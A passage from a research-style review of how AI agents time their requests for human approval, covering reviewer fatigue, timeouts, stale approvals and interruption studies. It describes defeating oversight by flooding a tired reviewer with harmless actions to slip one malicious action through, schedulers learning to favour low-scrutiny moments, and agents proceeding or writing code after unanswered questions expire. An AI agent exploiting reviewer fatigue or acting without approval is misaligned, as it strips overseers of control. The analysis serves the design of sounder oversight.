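In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, applied these ideas to AI agents, crediting FALCON and DeCCaF for them. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Most were deliberately hard to classify, including disguised deletion commands and actions that only look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. A guard combining fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allowed actions below a threshold and escalated the others to the reviewer.

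At first Turan assumed a perfect reviewer. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should be blocked, five for letting through one that needed approval, and one for escalating a safe action. Escalating almost everything then gave the lowest total penalty, because the guard couldn't reliably separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

Turan then assumed that the reviewer tires. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's reliability is

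r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how this changed the best policy.

| Requests before fatigue begins (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
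|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy in each case sends the reviewer between 80 and 90 of the 125 actions. Sending more lets more danger through, because the extra requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan says that this result is simulated and follows directly from the assumed curve. If the reviewer's reliability had stayed constant, escalating everything would have caught the most danger. The curve roughly matches evidence that scrutiny declines, but nobody has fitted its slope, floor or starting point to people who review agents.

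The percentages are even less certain than the shape. Of the 83 actions that count as dangerous, 52 only needed a person's permission, and a careful reviewer would presumably have approved some of those. The percentages also depend on the order of the requests. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the sequence, about 51% of them would get through under full escalation on the curve for C = 25. The reported figure is 57%, probably because more of them came late. Full escalation is still much safer than never asking, which lets every dangerous action through.

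In the same paper, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label all 125 actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but if they disagree about as much, p and the catch rates in the formula for Q will depend on who decides which proposals are harmful.

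Turan's curve can also be used to estimate how much harm a routine request adds by tiring the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is past the point where fatigue begins, and 20 more proposals are coming, each with an expected harm of ten dollars without review. If one additional request now lowers the reviewer's catch rate for those proposals from 90% to 88%, it adds four dollars of expected harm. Reviewing a command with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing 1,000 dollars of damage can prevent at most ten cents of expected harm, so the scheduler should let that command run without asking. When several agents share one reviewer, as in the model of competing questions by Wang and colleagues, one agent's routine request can make the reviewer more likely to miss another agent's dangerous one.

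### Why approvals are the wrong target

A working scheduler would need estimates of d_free and d_busy, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. The log records how quickly the reviewer answered and whether they approved the request. The obvious shortcut is to reward the scheduler for fast answers or approvals, and designers of other systems have done similar things for good reasons.

*Quick Question* (Ho, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to decide when to send phone users questions that take a few seconds to answer. The scheduler earned a reward for each answer, which shrank the longer the person took to respond. It lost 0.1 points when a question was ignored and five when one was dismissed. Fifteen people used this scheduler for five weeks, and another 15 used a more conventional one. People said they were available 73% of the time when the learned scheduler interrupted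 them, compared with 54% for the conventional one. But because people ignored most questions and dismissed few, the learned scheduler also learned to send many, and people answered only 27% of them. Some questions, such as multiplication problems, had a right answer, but the scheduler earned the same reward for a wrong one.

Google's Chrome browser has a model, used by millions of people, that learns directly from whether users accept requests. When a website asks to send notifications or see the user's location, the model predicts whether the user will agree. If agreement is very unlikely, Chrome shows a small, quiet prompt that is easy to ignore. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) defines an unwanted interruption as a prompt that doesn't lead the user to grant permission. By that measure, more than 99% of the notification prompts that the model quieted were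 unwanted. In a survey of 13,100 users, 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful.

Chrome's definition works for Chrome because a website whose prompt goes unnoticed doesn't get the permission. A scheduler that used it for an agent's approval requests would count it as a mistake to interrupt the reviewer with a harmful proposal that they then refuse, which is when the interruption is most useful. If the agent proceeds by default when a request times out, quieting the requests that the reviewer would probably refuse would also let those actions run.

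Even without that default, rewarding approvals favours moments of low scrutiny. In the example with the 43-second wait, a reviewer who refuses only harmful proposals approves 99.5% of requests when free and 99.8% when busy, so a scheduler that maximises approvals will choose the busy moments. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 6,000 requests in each condition, though careful reviewers probably also send back more harmless proposals with questions, which would widen it. Rewarding speed would have the same effect much sooner. If free reviewers take six minutes to read a migration and busy ones click yes after two seconds, the scheduler can learn to choose busy moments from a handful of requests, without any information about scrutiny.

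Turan suggests that future work could adapt a guard's thresholds based on which actions the reviewer always approves and which the reviewer always blocks. This could run into the same problem. On Turan's curve with C = 25, a reviewer who has seen 65 requests approves four out of five dangerous actions, and each approval in the log would count as evidence that such actions are safe. Turan would test new rules before using them, but this helps only if the test labels don't come from the same log. Real logs are just as ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate for code written by agents rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience, but the approval rate alone can't show whether the code had improved or the reviewers were reading less of it.

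### Tuning on planted cases

These objections concern what the scheduler learns from, which a developer could change. The developer could make the scheduler a separate program that the agent can't control, and base the scheduler's reward on planted harmful proposals, written as tests and blocked by the system even if the reviewer approves them. The scheduler would then learn when reviewers catch the most, which is what the formula needs.

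Several recent frameworks recommend planted cases, but to measure reviewers rather than to time requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adding known-bad outputs to the stream of approvals and tracking how many the reviewers detect. It also proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* tests for habituation with proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, because the system intercepts them. It argues that an agent whose reviewer approves as a formality has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that testers should use new cases with independently established answers and count false alarms as well as misses. Counting false alarms would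 expose a reviewer who scores well by refusing everything.

Planted cases are also far more informative than approvals. A developer would need about 40 planted cases at each kind of moment to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 20%, compared with the 6,000 ordinary requests. If the reviewer gets 40 requests a day and two of them are planted, collecting them would take about eight weeks.

But those two planted cases a day may make reviewers check more carefully, because there is more to find. When one genuine proposal in a hundred is harmful, the planted cases raise the harmful share of all requests from 1% to about 6%. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this effect in a language model that checked financial drafts for a wrong figure. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher, and at a rate of 2% it checked nothing in three out of four drafts.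 The result doesn't directly apply to people. If people behave the same way, reviewers would be more careful for as long as the planting continues. But if the developer measures catch rates for eight weeks, sets the schedule and then stops planting cases, the schedule would rely on catch rates that are too high.

Planted cases also measure only how well reviewers detect the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. A scheduler could learn that reviewers spot an obviously destructive command even between two emails, and then send them a subtly harmful migration at a similar moment. The planted set would need to include proposals that take several minutes to understand, which use up the most attention. Some of the reviewers who matter most check the work of AI research agents after AI monitors do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws in that work, such as code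 with a hidden backdoor, and reports that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of these reviewers.

Separating the scheduler from the agent is only a partial safeguard, because the agent still decides what to submit. Turan simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones, again with C = 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. Even without an attacker, an agent could produce as many requests by splitting its work into small steps that each need permission. A scheduler that responds only to the reviewer's calendar and keyboard activity would miss this, so it also has to count requests and limit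 how many each agent can send.

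## Models of what happens while an agent waits

In the formulas so far, a wait only costs a fixed number of cents per second until the reviewer answers. But a wait can also change who makes the decision and what the decision is about. Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can fail to prevent harm, because the agent may stop waiting or the facts may change before the answer arrives.

### Taking a decision back

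In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants called Friday, as part of a project named Electric Elves. Each assistant rescheduled its user's meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the first version learned from users' choices when to ask before acting. But once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

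The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. This helped, but one Friday wrongly cancelled the weekly research meeting when time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues blamed the one-shot handover, which assigns the decision to either the user or the agent and never adapts. They replaced it with strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. H(5)A, for example, means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time for the decision, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes.

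Let P(t) be the probability density of the user answering at time t, and W(t) the cost of having waited until then. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's decision and the agent's, taken here as constant. The expected value of asking and then taking the decision back at time T is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (Q_A − W(T)) × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where none does. If response times are exponential with an average of 1/ρ, differentiating shows that the agent should keep waiting as long as

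W′(T) < ρ(Q_H − Q_A)

This is the bounded deferral rule with the gap in decision quality in place of the disruption caused by interrupting someone. A time limit again makes sense only when delay becomes more harmful the longer it lasts, as it does when people are waiting in a meeting room.

The right time limit depends heavily on how quickly the user is likely to answer and how much their decision is worth. Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. Suppose the user's decision is worth ten dollars more than Friday's, and after t minutes, delay costs 20t cents a minute. Friday should then take the decision back after ten minutes if the user is at a workstation and after 50 seconds if the user is on a handheld device. If the user's decision is worth 100 dollars more, the limits are 100 minutes and just over eight minutes, so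 a fixed five-minute limit would be wrong in all four cases.

The group's final version used a Markov decision process, a planning method that scores each action by what might follow from it. Users could also impose hard rules, such as forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The system ran for about seven months with ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings, and none of the earlier failures recurred. This is encouraging, though its builders also used and evaluated it, without a control group.

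As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping the user's coworkers waiting, Friday's plans called for asking the user more often at first, then less often. When the penalty was high, a slow reply would have been too harmful, so Friday acted without the user's oversight even though its decisions were poor.

An agent that requests approval has already decided that it would go ahead by itself, so the quality gap is the expected harm that the reviewer would prevent. With the invented prices used earlier for free reviewers (a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 dollars of damage, half of it caught), the gap is five dollars. At the earlier price of 1.20 dollars per minute of delay, waiting for a reviewer who takes five minutes on average costs six dollars, so under the rule the agent would act without review. That may be reasonable for low stakes. But if the agent supplies the risk estimate,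 an agent that wrongly thinks its action is safe will also stop waiting too soon. Hard rules like the ones Friday's users set don't depend on that estimate.

### Asking early and working on

Friday's wait was a problem because all other work stopped. In the model by Wang and colleagues, several agents share one person and can do something useful while they wait. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for that information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question, and withdraw it if a later search finds the answer. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time.

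The model has four costs: delay for each unfinished task, a fee for each search, a fee for each question sent (the interruption) and a fee for each answer (the person's time). In one of the paper's examples, a search costs 0.1, and a period of delay, a question and an answer cost 1 each. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the missing information, in which case one search finds it. Working through the possibilities gives these expected costs:

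| Agent's other work | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, since searching has little downside and may spare the person a question. An agent with other work should ask sooner, because searching takes time from that work, while an answer can arrive as the work continues. In this example, asking at once saves very little but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Asking at once is also better only because the agent can keep searching while the person is away. If the agent had to stop searching after asking, asking at once would cost 4.00.

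Wang and colleagues also prove that no score calculated separately for each task can always identify the best question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer is probably not there. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected loss of 6.10 against 6.14 for B. When a third task, C, is added that only the person can resolve, it becomes better to answer B first, for an expected loss of 7.36 against 7.65 for A. This is because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C.

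Finding the best plan exactly is feasible only for a few tasks, so the researchers propose an approximation. It solves every task alone and every pair of tasks exactly, then uses the extra loss from sharing the person within each pair as a penalty for using that person's attention. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its loss was 0.07% above the optimum on average. Its loss was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules: always ask about the most urgent task, ask in random order, or search once and then ask. Most of this advantage comes from planning for each task alone, which was only 1.24% above the optimum without the pairwise penalties. The penalties mattered more with 48 tasks, where they reduced the loss by 12%.

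These results are for clarification questions, and the model assumes every answer is correct. In a test with language-model agents that chose suppliers, a script played the person and always returned the true requirement. An agent also can't search for an approval instead of asking. It can look up a delivery date, but it shouldn't treat an old message approving last month's migration as permission for this one.

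The advice to ask early does carry over. If the agent in the migration example still has tests to write, it should send its request before starting on them, so that it can work while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software in which a tool that needs approval returns a reference number and an estimated wait, and the agent can work on other tasks until the answer arrives.

### One reviewer, many requests

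Questions sent early still have to wait for the same person. Suppose that requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and that one reviewer with no other duties handles them in order. Review times also vary at random, and the reviewer can complete μ an hour on average. In queueing theory, the average time from request to answer is then

1 / (μ − λ)

With an average review of three minutes, μ is 20 an hour.

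| Requests an hour | Average review | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 18 | 90 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

At 18 requests an hour, the average request takes 30 minutes to be answered, with 27 minutes in line and 3 in review. One more request an hour doubles the average delay to an hour. If requests stay at 18 an hour, cutting the average review by 90 seconds makes answers arrive about 27 minutes sooner. This gives the reviewer a strong reason to read less, and a manager who looks only at response times will see a great improvement.

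Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, worked out what a rational reviewer would do about this. Their reviewer gets a rough impression of how likely an AI-produced draft is to contain an error, and checks it only if that probability is above

π* = θ / (κK)

Here K is the cost of an error that gets through, κ measures how quickly reading finds errors, and θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to the rest of the queue. As the queue grows, θ rises and more drafts go through unread. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes drafts with up to a one-in-three chance of an error without checking them, to keep the total cost down rather than out of fatigue or carelessness.

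Some evidence suggests that real reviewers respond in a similar way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Reading less may not even shorten the queue, because in Bartolucci and Vivo's model missed errors come back to the same team as repairs. Suppose the reviewer with 18 requests an hour now spends exactly 90 seconds on each, and one request in 20 comes back as a half-hour repair. The average workload is again three minutes per request, but their formula gives an average wait of 78 minutes before a review begins, compared with 27 originally, because everything behind a long repair has to wait.

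A second reviewer would be a safer way to get faster answers. If two people shared the 18 requests and still spent three minutes on each, an agent would wait 3.8 minutes on average for an answer. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, concludes more generally that developers can't decide which actions need a person without also deciding how many people will be available.

The queue formula assumes that requests keep arriving however long the line gets, but agents that stop until they have an answer send no new requests while they wait. Suppose that four agents each send a request after ten minutes of work on average. If they stop after each request, no more than four requests can be waiting. An answer then takes about six minutes on average, and each agent is idle for 37% of the time. If the agents carry on with other work instead, they send 24 requests an hour, more than the reviewer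 can handle, and the backlog grows by four every hour. So agents that ask early and keep working also need a limit on how many unanswered requests each can have.

### When nobody answers

If a system won't wait forever, its timeout default determines who makes the decision when the reviewer is silent.

| When time runs out, the agent | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| keeps waiting | Nobody, until the reviewer answers | The agent sits idle and the request goes out of date |
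| drops the action | Whoever wrote the policy | Work stays unfinished, and users may loosen the rules |
| goes ahead | The agent | Harmful actions run without review |
| turns to someone else | The substitute, a person or a model | The substitute may know less, or share the agent's mistake |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of the first default, in which an escalated action resumes only once a person, a more senior agent or an outside process responds. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, uses the second and treats a timeout as a refusal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives each approval task a deadline and lets the organisation's policy define a safe default. Doing nothing isn't always safe, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave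 it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

Some coding tools go ahead if the user doesn't respond. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that if users of its coding agent Jules navigate away, a timer will eventually approve the plan, so there is "no need to babysit". In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* announced a second agent that criticises plans that don't need a person's approval. Google reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%. This is useful, but a plan can succeed at its task and still include a step the user would have refused.

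A timer that lets unanswered actions run is riskier when the reviewer is busier. In the queue above, about 19% of answers take longer than ten minutes when ten requests arrive an hour, and 72% do when 18 arrive. With a ten-minute timer, somewhat fewer than 72% of actions would run unreviewed at the higher rate, because each one that times out shortens the queue. But the reviewer would still lose control over more actions at the busiest times, even if nobody changed a setting.

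Referring a request to another decision-maker avoids both leaving the agent idle and approving the request automatically. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of agents, an expired question stays open and goes to the superior of the agent responsible. The superior can ask for clarification, give the work to another agent or remove the need for the answer. The system never treats a missing answer as acceptance. A substitute can also take over before any wait begins. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer on than in manual mode. At that rate, 18 requests an hour would become about one every 11 hours. This would eliminate the queue, but the person could still lose track of the work between such rare requests.

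### Approvals that go out of date

An answer that arrives before the timeout can still be too late. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim for 4,800 dollars, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but paying the claim on that basis would now break the rule.

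One solution separates the approval, which is a record of a decision, from an allowance, which is the current permission to act. The system stores the facts, rules and authority behind each approval. If one of these changes, the allowance lapses and the system evaluates the action again. Unrelated changes have no effect. The system also checks the allowance immediately before the action runs, with no new event allowed in between. In a scripted test of 42 cases, 15 approvals became invalid. The system held back 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked anything, by design, so the test mainly confirms that the mechanism works as specified. The test didn't measure how often approvals become invalid in practice.

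Fatmi's Faramesh has a similar rule. It can permit an action, deny it or defer it until a person responds. If the person approves, the system updates its record of the current state and runs the same policy check again before the action can run. The system can therefore refuse an approved action if somebody has tightened the policy in the meantime.

In the migration example, this would catch a colleague's change to the table only if the recorded state included the table's structure. To catch an edit to the migration file, the state would also need to include the file's contents, because the three-word command would stay the same. Saving the agent's place has a similar limitation. *Agent-First Tool API* resumes an approved action with exactly the parameters it had when it paused, which prevents changes to the request but doesn't detect changes in the world. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026)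 ties an approval to the surrounding state and limits it to one use. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorises the payment, and an agent that retries a completed payment can't use the same approval again.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals become outdated in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system.

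To prevent this, they estimate how long each approval will stay valid by dividing the distance from the safety limit by the recent rate of change. Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, currently loses 4%, and has been changing by one percentage point a step. An approval should then last about six steps, so if the action would run after eight, the system uses a fallback. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. The method can't foresee sudden jumps, which are the more likely problem for a migration. A colleague's edit to a table gives no warning, so a check just before the action runs is more useful there than an expiry date.

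Rechecking also adds work if every stale approval goes back to the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer spends three minutes on each request and judges a snapshot taken when the agent sent it, and the facts behind each request change once every four hours on average. At ten requests an hour, only about 2% go stale before the answer, so rechecking barely lengthens the queue. At 18 an hour, the reviewer can't keep up. Once nine requests are waiting, about a tenth of them will be out of date by the time the reviewer finishes with them. The reviewer then completes fewer than 18 valid reviews an hour, so the queue grows and more requests go stale. Refreshing each request when the reviewer opens it would avoid most of this, because the reviewer would no longer spend time on a situation that has already changed.

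### Work built on a guess

An agent can also avoid waiting by guessing the answer to its own question. Wang and colleagues leave this out of their model and suggest it for future work, but coding tools already do it. According to nocode.tech, a technology site, Claude Code's clarification questions expired after 60 seconds, and the model was then instructed to proceed on its best judgement. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered part of a question and stepped away, the model guessed the rest. The timer didn't apply to permission prompts or plan approvals. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, describes an optional Codex setting that can have the same effect on planning questions.

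The distinction between questions and permissions is sensible, but a question that goes unanswered can in effect become an approval. In a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that an agent began writing code after its planning questions expired, although the user had wanted to settle the plan first. A reply called this a known issue.

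Whether guessing makes sense depends on how expensive the work is to undo. Let q be the chance that the guess is right, k the hourly cost of delay, and R(t) the cost of undoing t hours of work that relies on the guess. Another hour of work gains k if the guess is right and adds to the cost of undoing it if the guess is wrong. The agent should therefore continue only while

qk > (1 − q) R′(t)

Suppose the agent's guess about the person's answer has an 80% chance of being right, delay costs 30 dollars an hour, and undoing t hours of work costs 20t² dollars. The agent should work for three hours and then stop, even if the person hasn't answered. Code on a separate branch is easy to discard, so the agent could go on for longer. If the agent is writing customer records to one of two databases and doesn't know which is right, it should wait before writing the first record, because other programs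 may start to use the records within minutes.

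## Experiments on predicting and choosing the moment to interrupt

The formulas for timing alerts and approvals depend on how well a computer can tell when someone is interruptible and how much difference a better moment makes, which only experiments can settle. Most of the experiments date from the 2000s and took place in offices and laboratories. The interruptions were spoken prompts, puzzles and news stories, all much easier to deal with than a request to approve a migration script.

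### Sensors and human observers

*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues, 2003) reported on recordings from the offices of four university administrators, each recorded for 14 to 22 working days. About twice an hour, a computer asked the administrator aloud to rate their interruptibility from one to five. The recordings totalled 602 hours and included 672 prompts at which the administrator was present. Student assistants then watched the five minutes before each prompt and noted events that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as someone talking, typing or using the phone. This let the researchers find out which sensors would be useful before building any.

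The researchers trained several standard models to identify the moments that the administrators had rated least interruptible, 32% of the total. A model that never predicted such a moment would have been right 68% of the time, and the best trained model was right 78.1% of the time. It identified 118 of the 215 worst moments. If a system had interrupted only when this model predicted an acceptable moment, 19% of its interruptions would have come at one of the worst moments, compared with 32% if it had ignored the model. A more cautious version would have reduced this to 16%, but would also have held messages back at 99 acceptable moments instead of 50.

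Two years later, the same group compared the models with people. For the 2005 journal article *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues showed 40 observers 15- or 30-second clips of the administrators. The observers had to imagine walking into the office and deciding whether to interrupt.

| Who or what judged the moment | Correct | Correct by always guessing "interruptible" |
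|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Best model | 82.4% | 68.0% |
| One sensor for whether anyone is talking | 75.9% | 68.0% |
| Real microphone, plus simulated phone, keyboard and mouse sensors and the time of day | 76.9% | 68.0% |

When the observers had to estimate the exact rating from one to five, they did no better than guessing, and the most confident observers were no more accurate than the others. In half of the estimates, observers rated the administrator as more interruptible than the administrator had reported, and in only 19% as less interruptible. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt someone may be inclined to see that person as available. If so, a person waiting for an agent to finish is a poor judge of whether the reviewer is free.

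The comparison somewhat favours the models. The observers were strangers who saw half a minute at most, while the models could use events from the previous five minutes and had learned from other ratings by the same four administrators. A test on somebody new would have been harder. In Horvitz and Apacible's recordings, a model trained on one worker did worse on another than a constant guess. The four administrators also had similar jobs, which probably made it easier for one model to fit them all. Fogarty, Hudson and Lai later used real sensors and a wider range of office workers in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, and their results supported the earlier ones.

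The success of the talking sensor makes these systems cheap to build, but it also suggests that the models mostly learned that people don't like being interrupted in conversation. A quarter of the least interruptible moments were prompts that the administrator never answered, usually because they were on the phone or had a visitor, though Hudson and colleagues found that leaving these out made little difference. A microphone can't detect that a developer is silently working through a difficult paragraph. Computer activity may help here. The abstract of the Microsoft talk *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* describes models that used only an ordinary laptop and beat human observers at identifying the worst moments.

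A larger problem for approvals is that the ratings don't account for the nature of the interruption. Hudson and colleagues deliberately left it out of their question and expected later systems to weigh it separately. Someone who answers "one" to a question that takes two seconds may not have nine minutes to review a migration.

### Four ways to interrupt

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested predicting the right moment to interrupt against three other methods. Thirty-six people played a video game in which stretcher-bearers catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Eighty times in each round of four and a half minutes, a puzzle arrived that covered the game while the diplomats kept falling. Each puzzle showed a coloured shape, and the player had to choose which of two others matched it by colour or by shape, depending on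 a rule on the screen.

| Method | When the puzzle appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Promptest answers, but the most wrong answers |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash announced it | Most diplomats saved, but more puzzles left undone than with immediate |
| Mediated | When few diplomats were falling, or too many puzzles were waiting | Fewer diplomats saved than with negotiated, and no clear gain over immediate |
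| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest diplomats saved, and many puzzles left undone |

McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice, except where small differences in promptness are critical. He also measured both the time from each puzzle's arrival to its answer and the time the puzzle spent on the screen. With immediate interruption, people answered soonest after a puzzle arrived but took longest over it once they could see it. In the terms used for approvals, interrupting at once shortened the noticing time and lengthened the rest of the response.

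The number of wrong answers is the closest measure in these experiments to a catch rate. Immediate interruption produced the most wrong answers, but people also completed more puzzles under it than under the negotiated and scheduled methods. When wrong answers are counted as a share of the puzzles attempted, the only statistically clear difference is between immediate and scheduled interruption. The extra errors were probably slips made while switching tasks, since everything needed to solve a puzzle was on the screen. A reviewer who approves the dropped column makes a different kind of mistake, because the prompt never showed that the column would be dropped.

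The mediated method most resembles an interruptibility scheduler, and its result is discouraging. It estimated workload crudely, by counting only the diplomats on the screen. Players who chose their own moments could also consider where the next diplomat would land and how long a puzzle would take. Similarly, a reviewer knows whether the paragraph they are writing is nearly finished, which a scheduler has to infer.

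When players could choose when to do the puzzles, McFarlane noticed that some kept the hidden game in mind and fitted single puzzles into the gaps. Others let the puzzles pile up while the game was busy, then felt obliged to clear the whole queue once they had opened it. That second pattern would be a bad way to review migrations, though he didn't test either pattern statistically. Of the 36 players, 17 liked negotiation best and five ranked it last.

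### Interrupting at breakpoints

Another approach uses the structure of the person's work. Psychologists had found that people who watch a video of someone folding clothes or washing dishes largely agree on where one action ends and the next begins. Interruption researchers reasoned that someone interrupted at such a boundary has less to hold in mind and can resume more easily.

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), first had 25 people mark the breakpoints in recordings of three computer tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short film and finding a publication on the web. Then 16 other people did the tasks while an experimenter watched each person's screen remotely and triggered an interruption at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment or a random one. In the editing task, for example, the good moment was just after a correction and the bad moment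 was in the middle of one. The interruption was a full-screen news paragraph, and the person had to choose the best of three headlines for it.

People rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the bad moments than at the good ones, and their frustration 49% higher. (The paper's summary calls the first figure a 56% reduction, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% fall.) They also felt that interruptions at the bad moments were less respectful of their work. Part of the difference comes from the film task, in which an interruption at a bad moment covered the film while it was playing.

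The improvement over random moments is less certain. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at good ones, but with so few people this difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the seven ratings, only time pressure was significantly lower at good moments than at random ones. The timing had no measurable effect on how long people spent on the task or the interruption, or on how quickly they returned to their work. Adamczyk and Bailey note that their log recorded whole seconds, so it could have missed small differences in how quickly people returned. Their ten measures did not include whether people chose the right headline.

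Iqbal and Bailey did find in later experiments, summarised in *Oasis* (2010), that people resumed their work faster and were less frustrated when notifications were held until a breakpoint. They distinguish three sizes of breakpoint. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project for a media player is a coarse one. Interruptions were less disruptive at coarser breakpoints.

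In those studies, an experimenter decided by hand when to send each notification, a step that Oasis automates. An application sends Oasis a request to hold a message until the next breakpoint of a given size. Oasis monitors events on the computer, detects a suitable breakpoint using statistical models trained on examples that people have labelled, and then signals the application. It can find coarse breakpoints from general system activity, but it needs a plug-in for each program to find smaller ones.

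*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) tested such models on new sequences of work. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but did not reliably distinguish their sizes. Even so, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. The best size of breakpoint depended on what the notification was about.

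Confusing the sizes of breakpoints matters little for a meeting reminder, but a request to approve a migration needs a long gap, which is more likely at the end of a report than at the end of a paragraph. Even a coarse breakpoint doesn't always provide a long gap, since someone who has just left a report may have left to join a meeting.

### Returning to the interrupted work

Interruptions do harm beyond the time spent answering them. Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions during them, using news headlines and questions that required reasoning about the stock market. According to Iqbal and Bailey's summary, people interrupted during a task took up to 27% longer to complete it, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as much anxiety. Timing within a task matters too. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz sent people instant messages while they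 searched through lists. People interrupted early in a search were more likely to forget what they were looking for than people interrupted late.

People take much longer to return to an interrupted task outside the laboratory. In a 2007 field study, *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computer activity of 27 people for two weeks. A switch caused by an email or instant message alert lasted nearly ten minutes on average, and people then took another 10 to 15 minutes to get back to focused work on the original task. They often did other useful things before they returned.

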